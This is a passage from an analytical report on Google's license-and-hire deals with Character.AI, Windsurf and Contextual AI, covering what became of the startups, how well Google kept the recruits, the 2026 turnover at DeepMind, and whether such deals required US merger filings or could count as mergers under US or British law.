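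That comparison is rough, partly because accounts differ on what the $2.4 billion for Windsurf covered. Babu and Cai describe it as license fees, while Sacra describes it as the price of the staff and the license together. It may include the recruits' pay, which the Contextual AI figure leaves out. The $2.7 billion for Character.AI is also a press figure. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) gives it as the reported payment for the license.

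### Character.AI after its founders left

Most of Character.AI's staff stayed with the company after its 2024 deal with Google, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel, became interim chief executive. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reported that existing investors were to sell their shares as part of the deal. Inflection's investors, by contrast, received money and kept their shares.

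CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* quotes Character.AI's announcement that it would put more resources into new products and post-training, the later stages that shape how an existing model behaves. It would use either its own language models or other companies'. This plan was sensible because the startup had just lost the people who knew most about building models from scratch.

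Character.AI kept operating for about two years. It appointed Karandeep Anand as chief executive and added interactive books, comics and short video dramas to its chatbots. On September 18, 2026, it announced that Anand was leaving to become Disney's chief technology officer. Anand expected members of the technical team to follow, according to Character.AI's *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Disney had demanded that the startup stop using Disney characters, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Disney names Character.AI's chief executive as its first CTO*.

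On October 12, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or, as in this case, looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" over the past year. It warned that it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running.

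Two bidders won parts of Character.AI at auction, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which Dent (2026) calls a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, website, apps and AI models. Disney, which had made the opening offer that rival bidders had to beat, won a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with some of the company's claims, for $20 million.

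Disney's part in this looks a lot like another license-and-hire deal. Disney hired the chief executive, was likely to get some of the technical staff, and won a non-exclusive license without buying the company. Microsoft paid Inflection to waive claims over its hiring, and Disney's purchase of the claims would have the same effect if they include any about Anand and his colleagues.

The two winning bids total about $52 million, or 2 percent of what Google had reportedly paid 28 months earlier. Google and the bidders bought different things, and bankruptcy auctions rarely bring high prices. Even so, most of the company's value had either left with the founders or disappeared afterwards.

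Public information doesn't show how much Google's deal contributed to the bankruptcy. Losing the founders and part of the research team probably hurt the company, and "operational headwinds" is vague enough to include a shortage of experienced staff. But the company stressed problems from the past year, not from 2024, and it might have faced the same legal and regulatory trouble with Shazeer still in charge. It also lost its chief executive to Disney less than a month before the filing.

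The bankruptcy shows that such a deal can leave the remaining shareholders with the risk. The company's investors were to sell their shares in 2024, so any later loss would have fallen on those remaining shareholders, probably including employees who had stayed.

### Windsurf's quick sale

Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf on July 14, 2025, three days after the Google deal. The purchase included the editor, brand, customers and remaining intellectual property. Sacra argues that splitting the company preserved a working product, because developers who used Windsurf still had a team supporting it.

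The non-exclusive license probably made the sale much easier. Cognition could buy the intellectual property and keep developing the editor, even though Google could also use some of the same technology. If Google had taken broad exclusive rights, Cognition might have needed Google's permission to sell the product it bought.

Windsurf and Character.AI made similar deals with Google but fared very differently afterwards. Windsurf was sold quickly to a company in the same business, which already had its own engineers and leaders and could use Windsurf's product immediately. Character.AI tried to carry on alone and found buyers only after it went bankrupt. Two cases are too few to show that a quick sale is generally better, but the company that remains after such a deal may have less to sell if it waits.

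### Contextual AI under Jay Chen

Contextual AI has so far followed Character.AI's path, continuing as an independent company under an interim chief executive from its own staff. AI Engineer reported that the remaining product team was to stay under Jay Chen. HumanX's *Jay Chen*, a speaker profile for a technology conference, calls him the interim chief executive and says he is leading the company "through its next phase of growth". Speakers or their employers usually supply such profiles, so this is the closest thing to a first-hand source.

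Chen began his career as an engineer at Nvidia and later worked in sales and marketing at two data companies, Starburst and Confluent. His background suits a company that has a finished product to sell and fewer researchers to develop new ones.

Neo4j's page about the conference suggests that Chen already had the title when he spoke there in April 2026, but another page on the conference's website lists Kiela as chief executive. That page may predate the change of leadership.

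There has been little public news about the company since May. It hasn't announced a permanent chief executive, and there are no reports on whether Qualcomm and the other large customers have stayed. Customers that signed multi-year contracts before the deal might not leave until renewal, so a loss of confidence wouldn't necessarily be visible in the first six months.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is only weak evidence that Contextual AI will fail too. Character.AI ran a consumer service and had serious legal and regulatory problems, while Contextual AI sells software to businesses and has no comparable problems on the public record. Contextual AI had already let customers run its agents on other companies' language models, so it can keep selling its platform without training a new model of its own.

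A more likely danger is that the product slowly falls behind. Other companies' document parsers and database tools had improved quickly in the year before the deal, and Contextual AI now has to keep up after losing more than 20 of its researchers. It could license better components, as it did when it used Gemini to read documents, but it would depend more on suppliers that sell competing products. It could also look for a buyer, as Windsurf did. A non-exclusive license to Google would not prevent a sale, although Google could also use the technology the buyer acquired.

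### Shazeer's return to Google

Shazeer is the best-known person to join Google through one of these deals. He first worked there from 2000 to 2021, according to CRN, and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He and De Freitas helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Shazeer left in frustration when Google was slow to turn it into a product.

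Kahn adds that people believe Shazeer wrote an anonymous memo before he left, calling Google too bureaucratic and too cautious to beat smaller rivals. Google's slowness later looked like a serious mistake, because OpenAI released ChatGPT while LaMDA was still largely unavailable to the public.

After the 2024 deal, Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini. The results were good for a while. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency, according to the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. A large team built that model, so Shazeer's share of the credit is unclear, but Google clearly gained more from the deal than the prestige of hiring him.

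On June 18, 2026, about 22 months after the deal, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He did not give a public reason. Kahn largely rejects the simplest explanation, money, because Shazeer had reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal and probably held generous Google stock awards, though OpenAI was expected to go public within months, which could have made an early stake there worth even more. Current and former employees told Kahn that Shazeer's old complaints about bureaucracy and caution still applied, so he may have left for much the same reasons as in 2021.

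The timing might also reflect Shazeer's contract, since people have less reason to stay once they have received the last of their deferred pay. Kahn presumes that any deferred-pay period had ended, but Shazeer's terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether he waited for a final payment or gave up some money.

Neither Kahn nor Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that De Freitas also left or says how many of the other Character.AI researchers were still at Google. The departure of Shazeer, the most valuable recruit, is therefore very weak evidence of whether the rest of the team stayed.

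### The people from Windsurf and Contextual AI

Kahn and Nolan do not include Mohan or Douglas Chen among the departures they describe, but the coverage raises doubts about how much Mohan and Chen's arrival changed Google's priorities. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a coding startup's leaders and technology in the summer of 2025. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan that many of the lab's mistakes began that same summer, when it failed to prioritize Gemini's coding abilities.

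A year later, Google's models were well behind rivals on tests of coding agents, according to Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in this area. The Windsurf recruits may still have done excellent work. A coding product depends on the model underneath it, and 40 or so newcomers can't decide how such a large laboratory uses its computing power.

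Kiela's group had been at Google DeepMind for a little over six months by early December 2026, assuming they started soon after the deal became public. Kiela is probably still there, but the main evidence is that no one has reported Kiela or any colleague leaving. No report describes what the group is working on, and AI Engineer's page on Contextual AI covers the agreement to hire them but nothing later.

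### Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026

The group had arrived shortly before several researchers left DeepMind that summer. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, joined Anthropic too. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had already left to start a company. Google's shares fell more than 5 percent on the Monday after the Shazeer and Jumper announcements, a drop Kahn attributes to the news.

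Google was also late in releasing an important model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. It presented the model in May and promised to release it in June, but the model was still in testing in August. Employees told Nolan that rivals were recruiting aggressively, that people were frustrated at being behind, and that some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google gave some staff large retention bonuses.

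Other staff objected to Google's military work. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. A group in London started a campaign for union recognition in May, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the agreement in June.

On August 5, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the changes the biggest executive overhaul in AI since OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023.

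Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving after 27 years. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer, were starting a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. Pichai and Hassabis said Google would be a founding investor, so Dean's exit was friendlier than a move to a rival laboratory.

Three engineers told Nolan that the reorganization shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought the lab was losing some of its independence, partly because Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and its research freedom. Contextual AI was based in Mountain View, so if the engineers are right, its former researchers may now be closer to the decision-makers.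 Either way, their new employer changed considerably within three months of hiring them.

### How well the deals keep people

Most of the well-known people who left Google DeepMind in 2026 had not joined through a license-and-hire deal. Jumper, Silver and Dean had been there for years. The pressures that employees described to Nolan, such as long hours and the appeal of owning shares in a rival, affected people however Google had hired them. Turnover was high at other AI labs too. Barret Zoph, for example, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had left again by late June.

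People hired through these deals may be harder to keep than other employees. Founders have shown that they are willing to leave a large company, and after a big payout they can afford to do it again. Shazeer had already left Google once. Researchers who followed a founder to Google might also have weaker ties to it than those who chose it independently.

But one departure among a few founders is very weak evidence either way. Five founders are known to have moved in the three deals: Shazeer, De Freitas, Mohan, Douglas Chen and Kiela. From the day each deal became public to June 18, 2026, they could have worked at Google for about 5.7 years in total. The calculation below uses invented departure rates and assumes each founder decides independently.

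| Assumed chance that a founder leaves in a given year | Chance of at least one departure among the five by that date |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 25 percent |
| 15 percent | 60 percent |
| 30 percent | 87 percent |

Even if founders rarely left, there would have been a one-in-four chance that at least one did. Shazeer's move therefore doesn't show whether these deals retain people well.

A useful test would compare the share of all Windsurf and Contextual AI recruits still at Google after two or three years with the share of equally senior researchers whom Google hired through ordinary recruitment at the same time. Google has these figures but has not published them. The comparison would also have to run past the recruits' last promised payment, since they may be staying until then for the money. Six months is much too short to judge the Contextual AI deal.

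Keeping people may not have been Google's only goal. It got nearly two years of Shazeer's work on Gemini while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and it could consider the deal worthwhile even though he left. His move to OpenAI makes the loss greater because, although he can't lawfully take Google's code there, he can take his judgment about which ideas are worth trying. Axios describes that judgment as part of what makes such researchers valuable.

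Axios also points out that one or two important hires can attract others and that a major departure can lead to more. This matters particularly for Contextual AI's researchers, because they moved as a group. If Kiela left Google to start another company, some of the researchers who joined with him might leave too.

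## Why the deal needed no merger filing in the United States

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) and wait before completing it. The two agencies share enforcement of US merger law.

Alphabet and Contextual AI almost certainly did not have to file such a report. Alphabet could ordinarily have bought the whole company for the same money without filing one. The usual explanation, which Babu and Cai also give, is that the deal hired staff and licensed technology instead of buying the company. That explains why deals worth billions of dollars go without a filing, but it explains little about this one.

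### The tests for a filing

A deal needs a filing only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The buyer is acquiring voting shares, assets, or an interest in a business that is not a corporation.
2. The buyer will end up holding more than $133.9 million worth of them.
3. The parties are large enough. One side needs assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million, and the other needs assets (or, in some situations, sales) of at least $26.8 million. This condition drops away if the acquisition is worth more than $535.5 million.
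4. No exemption applies. There are exemptions for certain purchases of farmland, housing, and oil and gas assets, for example, but these would not fit the purchase of a software startup.

The FTC's guidance adds that at least one party must take part in commerce, which nearly every business does.

The FTC adjusts the dollar figures each year to reflect the size of the US economy. The figures above come from Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) and apply to deals that close on or after February 17, 2026. Kiela was still speaking as Contextual AI's chief executive in March, so the deal very probably closed after February 17. If it closed earlier, the threshold was $126.4 million, still well above the reported payments.

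Each party's size includes its ultimate parent and everything that parent controls, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains. Google DeepMind's size therefore includes all of Alphabet.

When a deal meets the tests, the buyer and the seller both have to file. The fee for a deal worth less than $189.6 million is $35,000, which is trivial next to the price, but the delay matters more. The companies generally have to wait 30 days before closing, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026). The agencies can end this period early, or prolong it by issuing a "Second Request" for further documents and information.

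By the time of the Contextual AI deal, companies could use a shorter merger filing form. A federal court in Texas had thrown out a longer form in February 2026, which let companies return to the nearly 50-year-old one it had replaced, according to the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026).

The agencies can still challenge a deal below the threshold under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

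### How the rules treat licenses and hiring

A license-and-hire deal usually fails the first test because the buyer acquires neither shares nor assets. The FTC office that runs the filing system has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset for HSR purposes. Hiring a startup's employees isn't reportable either, even if the startup depends on them. Lawyers at HSF Kramer, who have defended such deals against accusations of evasion, add that the price makes no difference. Nvidia could therefore pay $20 billion in its license-and-hire deal with Groq, another chip maker, without filing.

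A 1999 letter to the FTC illustrates the staff's position. A company was buying rights to an anti-anxiety drug for $15.12 million, just over the $15 million filing threshold at the time. The deal included patent licenses that left the seller free to keep using the patents. The buyer's management valued those licenses at between $500,000 and $2.25 million and subtracted them from the price, leaving reportable assets worth $12.9 million to $14.6 million. The buyer's lawyers concluded that it didn't have to file, and FTC staff agreed.

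The staff also use "exclusive" narrowly. The FTC (2007) advised that an exclusive trademark license is an acquisition of assets if it gives the licensee all rights to use the trademark. But FTC staff considered a license non-exclusive when the owner had promised not to license anyone else and had kept the right to make the products itself.

This distinction matters for the Contextual AI deal because nobody has disclosed whether Google's license is exclusive. Contextual AI still sells its platform, so it has evidently kept the right to use its own software. Under the staff's approach, the license would probably be non-exclusive even if Contextual AI had promised not to offer the same technology to Microsoft or OpenAI.

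The staff's advice is informal, does not bind the commission, and has limits. In one case, the FTC (2001) advised that the right to collect royalties from non-exclusive licenses is an asset because it is an existing stream of income. The commission can also change the rules, as it did in 2013 when it began to require filings for certain pharmaceutical licenses that it had previously regarded as non-exclusive. It had made no equivalent change for software when Google hired Kiela's group.

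### What buying Contextual AI would have required

The table applies the tests to the deal and to some alternatives. The $300 million price is an arbitrary example.

| Deal | Value | Shares or assets? | Above $133.9 million? | Filing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive license and hiring | $80–100 million | No | No | No |
| Fully exclusive license and hiring | $80–100 million | Yes | No | No |
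| Whole company at the price Alphabet paid | $80–100 million | Yes | No | No |
| Whole company at a higher price | $300 million | Yes | Yes | Only if Contextual AI was large enough |
| Whole company at PitchBook's 2024 estimate | $609 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the higher reported payment, from Bloomberg Law, is about $34 million below the threshold.

This comparison questionably assumes that the whole company would have cost the same. To sell everything, Contextual AI's shareholders would presumably have wanted the same payment plus whatever the remaining company was worth to them, including any cash it had. The total would have crossed the threshold if the remaining company was worth more than $33.9 million, given a payment of $100 million, or more than $53.9 million, given a payment of $80 million.

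Contextual AI may have been valuable, since it had large customers and may have had plenty of cash left. But a software company about to lose its chief executive and many of its researchers may not be worth much.

PitchBook's estimate makes it more likely that a purchase of the company would have required a filing. The price would have stayed below the filing threshold only if the company had lost about 78 percent of its estimated value in 21 months. However, the estimate was unconfirmed, and nobody has published a newer one.

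A deal priced above the threshold but at no more than $535.5 million requires a filing only if the parties are also large enough. Alphabet easily is, but Contextual AI would have needed at least $26.8 million in assets or, in some situations, sales. If Contextual AI had already spent most of its funding, Alphabet might have been able to buy it for $300 million without filing.

A low price would not always have avoided a filing, because when a company buys assets, the rules use their fair market value if it is higher than the price. Alphabet could not have avoided a filing by paying $100 million for assets worth $150 million.

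The structure may therefore have spared Google from having to file, but only if buying the whole company would have cost at least a third more than the higher reported payment. Google's lawyers may also have reused a structure that had worked before, without thinking much about the threshold.

Google's Windsurf deal clearly avoided a filing because of its structure. The $2.4 billion that Google paid was about 19 times the $126.4 million threshold in force in July 2025. It was also far above $505.8 million, the value above which the size of the parties did not matter that year, according to Leafstedt and Mao (2026), in *FTC Announces Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026*. Google would have had to file and wait if it had bought the whole company for that sum, but it did not have to for a non-exclusive license.

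### The rule against avoidance devices

Under Rule 801.90 of the HSR regulations, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" the filing requirement. They apply the ordinary tests to "the substance of the transaction" instead.

The agencies have used the rule only occasionally. In the late 1980s, when the threshold was $15 million, investors who crossed it had to notify the company whose shares they were buying, which was a problem for anyone planning a hostile takeover. Some investors had an investment bank buy the extra shares under an agreement that let either side later require the bank to transfer them to the investor. The government argued that the bank was only the investor's agent. Three such cases were settled in 1988, and one defendant, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000.

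The British construction company Beazer used a partnership to similar effect. In September and October 1987, it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company, staying just under the threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, which bought more Koppers shares. No partner owned half of the partnership, which was too new to have a balance sheet, so it formally did not meet the size test.

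Beazer did file when it later made a public offer for Koppers, which closed in June 1988. In January 1989, it effectively bought the two institutions' Koppers shares on terms agreed in advance. The agencies said Beazer had created the partnership to avoid filing for the earlier purchases. Beazer settled in 1992 for $760,000.

The next important case was much larger. In March 2016, Toshiba was under pressure over its accounts and needed to record the sale of its medical equipment subsidiary before its financial year ended on March 31. The buyer, Canon, could not file and get clearance in time. The companies arranged the sale in steps:

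1. Toshiba divided the ownership of the subsidiary into voting shares, one non-voting share and options to acquire more voting shares.
2. A newly created company took all the existing voting shares for $900.
3. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options.
4. In December, after filing and getting clearance, Canon used the options to take control.

Neither purchase in March appeared to require a merger filing. But the new company was due a fixed fee whatever happened to the subsidiary, so it had no real stake in how the business did. Canon carried that risk, and Toshiba already had its money. The agencies therefore alleged that Canon had really bought the business in March. In June 2019, Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each.

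The FTC raised the Canon case again in November 2025, when the drug maker Novo Nordisk proposed to pay $6 billion for shares in Metsera, a developer of weight-loss drugs, before making a merger filing. Pfizer, which had already obtained clearance, bought Metsera instead.

The newest case is closer in size to the Contextual AI deal. In July 2024, Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, a heart valve developer, for $115 million plus possible later payments, when the threshold was $119.5 million. It also agreed to invest $25 million in non-voting shares of the seller, Genesis MedTech. Such shares don't count toward the threshold. The FTC alleged that the investment was part of the price, bringing the total to $140 million.

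*FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation*, an analysis by Cooley, quotes an email in which Edwards reportedly described the structure as "below the threshold! Intentional". In July 2026, Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, while denying wrongdoing. The combined $12 million was the largest penalty ever for failing to file, but only about 16 percent of the theoretical maximum, which Cooley calculated as 721 days at $53,088 a day for each company.

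### Applying the rule to license-and-hire deals

The argument that companies use license-and-hire deals to avoid merger filings is based on what the deals do to the startup. In their request for comment, the FTC and DOJ said that some such deals leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". If buying the startup would have had much the same effect and required a filing, the license can look like a purchase structured to avoid that filing. Several senators have suggested this about Nvidia's deal with Groq.

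The FTC staff's reading of Rule 801.90 partly supports this argument. In a 2019 post about the Canon case, FTC staff wrote that the test is whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. They rejected some lawyers' view that a legitimate overall purpose made a structure safe. Toshiba may have had a legitimate need for money, but it got the money quickly only because it did not wait for clearance. A structure chosen for an unrelated tax benefit would be acceptable, even if it also removed the need for a filing.

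In 2020, FTC staff described this as a "but for" test of whether the parties would have chosen the same form for their deal if they hadn't had to file and wait.

A buyer can choose a license-and-hire deal both to avoid HSR Act review and for other business reasons. These deals are faster partly because they skip the Act's waiting period, but a buyer would want to choose its recruits and leave the startup's obligations behind even without the Act. Internal emails might show which motive mattered more, as they did in the Edwards case.

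However, FTC staff wrote in the same post that a motive to avoid review does not violate the rule unless the substance of the deal is reportable. For example, an investor can deliberately buy shares worth slightly less than the threshold, because a purchase of that size is not reportable.

The reported figures therefore make a Rule 801.90 case against the Contextual AI deal very hard to imagine. Even if Google chose the structure purely to avoid a filing, and the agencies treated the license and the hiring as a purchase of the whole company, the price would be $80 million to $100 million, which needed no filing. The agencies would have to find at least another $34 million or so that was really part of the price, like Edwards' investment in Genesis, or show that Google had in substance acquired assets worth far more than it paid. No public evidence suggests either. The recruits' pay may be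 large, but genuine pay for future work is not payment for the company.

The rule matters more for deals such as Windsurf, where the payment was far above the threshold. The lawyers at HSF Kramer argue that even there the precedents require more than a wish to avoid filing. They found several warning signs in the earlier cases:

- one party secretly acting as another's agent
- payment of all or nearly all the price before the filing
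- ownership that changes hands again after clearance
- an early transfer of the risk of loss or the chance of gain
- a series of steps that would have needed a filing if the parties had combined them

In their view, the hiring company in a typical license-and-hire deal has no hidden right to take over the startup later, and the startup's owners still bear the risk of its success or failure. Groq, for example, stayed in business and could license its technology to other companies.

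HSF Kramer's lawyers also describe a new business in which two companies each own 49 percent and an unrelated investor owns 2 percent, so that the business has no parent and fails the size test. They consider this lawful if the investor really keeps the 2 percent. If the two companies have arranged to take over that stake later, the agencies would have grounds to use the rule, as they did against Beazer. The lawyers compare the freedom to plan a deal this way to tax planning, since nobody has to arrange their affairs to pay as much tax as possible.

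This is a fair reading of the cases, but there are few of them and all ended in settlements, so no court used them to decide how far the rule extends. The lawyers accept that other warning signs could count, and the FTC staff's test is broader than their list. But the agencies would have to explain why a non-exclusive license and some job offers are in substance an acquisition of assets, when FTC staff have long treated neither as one. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes the question as unsettled.

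HSF Kramer's lawyers concede that the rule could apply if the startup dissolves after granting a non-exclusive license. The startup could then no longer use the technology or license it to anyone else, so the license would be exclusive in practice. The large company would have the technology to itself, almost as if it had bought it.

A startup that survives with a handful of employees is harder to classify. Adept had only four people left and may not have been able to do much with its technology. The lawyers' concession leaves open how inactive a startup must be before the license it grants becomes exclusive in practice.

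Google's earlier deals don't fit the conceded case well, because buyers came forward for the technology that Windsurf and Character.AI still held. Contextual AI is still in business. If it dissolved and nobody took over its software, Google's license might look exclusive, but at $100 million or less it would still be below the filing threshold.

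## Whether hiring a team and licensing its technology can count as a merger

US agencies can challenge a merger of any size, before or after it closes, whether or not the companies had to report it. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said in January 2026 that the FTC can examine deals in which a company hires a startup's staff instead of buying the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The Contextual AI deal needed no filing, but the agencies could still try to sue over it under Section 7 of the Clayton Act.

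Section 7 forbids acquiring another company's stock or assets when doing so may substantially lessen competition. Nothing suggests that Google took stock in Contextual AI, so a challenger would have to show that Google acquired assets and that competition would probably suffer as a result. Lawyers disagree about whether license-and-hire deals transfer assets. Harm to competition looks even harder to prove in this case.

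### Know-how as an asset

Fridman makes the fullest argument that these deals transfer assets, in a 2026 comment for the University of Chicago Law Review. The comment is mainly about merger filings, but much of it applies to Section 7 too. In 1960 a federal court in New York, in a case against Columbia Pictures, treated "acquire" and "assets" as everyday words that cover "a broad spectrum of transactions". The court added that something could be an asset even if accountants did not record it as one. Other courts have counted patents and trademarks as assets.

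Know-how is harder to classify because nobody holds a legal title to it. Fridman reasons that one company can acquire it if another can sell it, and points to divestiture orders, which require merging companies to sell part of their business to preserve competition. Several of these orders list know-how among the things to be sold. A 2019 order involving the food distributor US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees".

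On this view, the know-how is the asset, and the employees carry it from one company to the other. Fridman takes the large payment to the startup as a sign that the buyer is getting more than workers, but does not argue that hiring people is an acquisition in itself.

Fridman also argues that the payments are too large for ordinary non-exclusive licenses. Since 2020, licenses for AI data have typically cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year. As of 2018, the largest upfront fee for a drug license was $240 million, far less than the $620 million Microsoft paid Inflection for its license. The argument is weaker for Contextual AI, because Alphabet's payment of $80 million to $100 million is well below the drug record and would fit the range for data licenses if it covered two years or more. The comparison with data licenses is rough, since data and software are different products.

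A senior FTC antitrust staffer agreed with Fridman's conclusion in March 2026, arguing that these deals clearly involve acquiring assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*).

### The case against calling it an acquisition

Hiring Kiela doesn't give Google the control it would have over a patent it bought, which it could keep, sell and stop others from using. He is free to resign and take his knowledge to OpenAI, as Shazeer did. If the license is non-exclusive, Contextual AI also still has all the software it had before the deal, and it is still in business to sell it.

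*Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarizes a panel discussion held a week before the Contextual AI deal became public. Ryan Quillian, a Covington & Burling lawyer who used to work at the FTC, told the panel that Section 7 of the Clayton Act would be difficult to apply to deals of this kind because they often transfer no shares or assets and rarely include an exclusive license. He also pointed to Section 6 of the act, under which human labor is not a commodity. Challenging such a deal would also be awkward for the FTC because it has promoted workers' freedom to change jobs.

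Fridman's distinction between people and their know-how partly answers the point about labor, but the divestiture orders are an imperfect precedent. Fridman acknowledges that none of them defined employees themselves as assets. The orders also covered know-how as part of a package that a company had to sell, whereas Contextual AI's researchers could have taken their general expertise to Google without the company's permission.

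The FTC's own past advice would also make its case harder. Its staff have long said that a non-exclusive license is not an asset under the filing rules in Section 7A of the Clayton Act, and Section 7 uses the same word. The advice doesn't bind a court, but Google's lawyers would quote it.

Fridman suggests that regulators consider three things: the size of the payment, the share of the staff who moved, and whether the buyer took over the startup's old business while the startup changed direction. By these criteria, the Inflection deal looks much like a merger. The Contextual AI deal doesn't, because the payment was much smaller, perhaps three-quarters of the employees stayed, and the company still sells the same kind of software. A court could therefore accept Fridman's theory for Inflection but reject it for Contextual AI.

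### Britain's ruling on Microsoft and Inflection

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in September 2024 that Microsoft's license-and-hire deal with Inflection could count as a merger. British merger law is broader than Section 7. It applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. The law doesn't require any particular combination of assets.

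The CMA used a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case about the ferry company SeaFrance. It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market. If so, it then had to ask whether the extra benefit came from those people and assets having already worked together.

Microsoft argued that it had gained only what any employer could.

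| Microsoft's argument | The CMA's answer |
|---|---|
| Employees resigned individually, and no job offer depended on anyone else accepting | The core team moved together in practice, and Microsoft made the offers only after securing a waiver of legal claims |
| The staff and the license were ordinary inputs, not a business | Microsoft got a team with existing projects and shared know-how that could start work immediately |
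| The license was there to protect the new employees from lawsuits | Microsoft also gained access to the technology that those employees had been developing |
| Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and controlled its future | The former team continued at least Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft |

The CMA decided that acquiring the team and its know-how would have counted as a merger even without the license. It reasoned that AI products quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep developing them, so the development team is central to the business.

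The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's British sales were too small to qualify, so the CMA used an alternative test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service. It counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft had between 60 and 70 percent of British visits to a selection of chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection's Pi added at most 5 percentage points, but the test doesn't require a large increase.

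After deciding that the Inflection deal was a merger, the CMA cleared it. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the sample and was not gaining users, though many of its rivals were. Pi was designed to be emotionally intelligent, but competitors did not see this as much of a threat and could copy any features that became popular. Inflection had also begun offering its language model to businesses, but the potential customers the CMA heard from did not find it more attractive than established alternatives. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

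According to Fridman, the European Commission and Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger in principle. Neither blocked it. The Commission closed its inquiry after the countries that had asked for it withdrew their requests, and the German authority found that Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

The British approach could cover the Contextual AI deal if the company's research group counted as "part of the activities" of the business. Kiela and more than 20 researchers had worked together before and moved together, which is the kind of benefit the CMA looks for. But in the Microsoft case, the CMA also had internal documents about what Inflection's former team would do at Microsoft. Nobody has published anything similar about Kiela's group, and Contextual AI's product team stayed behind. Even if the deal qualified as a merger in Britain, the clearance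 of Microsoft's deal suggests the CMA would want evidence that Contextual AI was an important competitor.

### Predicting what a startup would have become

A US court would also have to consider the deal's future effects. The words "may be" in Section 7 mean that the government has to show probable harm but does not have to wait for it to occur. In *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), the National Association of Attorneys General applies older merger cases to startups with few sales.

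In one of these cases, *General Dynamics* (1974), a coal company's past production made it look like a strong competitor. The Supreme Court found that it was weaker than it looked, because much of its coal was already mined or promised to customers. The association suggests that a startup can be stronger than it looks, because its small sales may hide good technology and a strong team.

A court can also consider competition over products that are not yet on sale. In *Illumina* (2023), a federal appeals court accepted the FTC's definition of a market for the research, development and sale of tests that detect many types of cancer. Only one company had begun selling such a test, but others were competing to develop theirs. The decision would help the government argue that Google had weakened future competition in document-answering software.

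A court could judge Contextual AI's prospects by its funding, valuation, technology, product plans and customers' opinions. The public evidence is mixed. Qualcomm used the product in production, and investors had valued the company highly in 2024. But the company had announced no new funding for 21 months, and competitors had beaten several of its benchmark results. Google could argue that Contextual AI resembled the coal company in *General Dynamics*, whose past performance made its prospects look better than they were.

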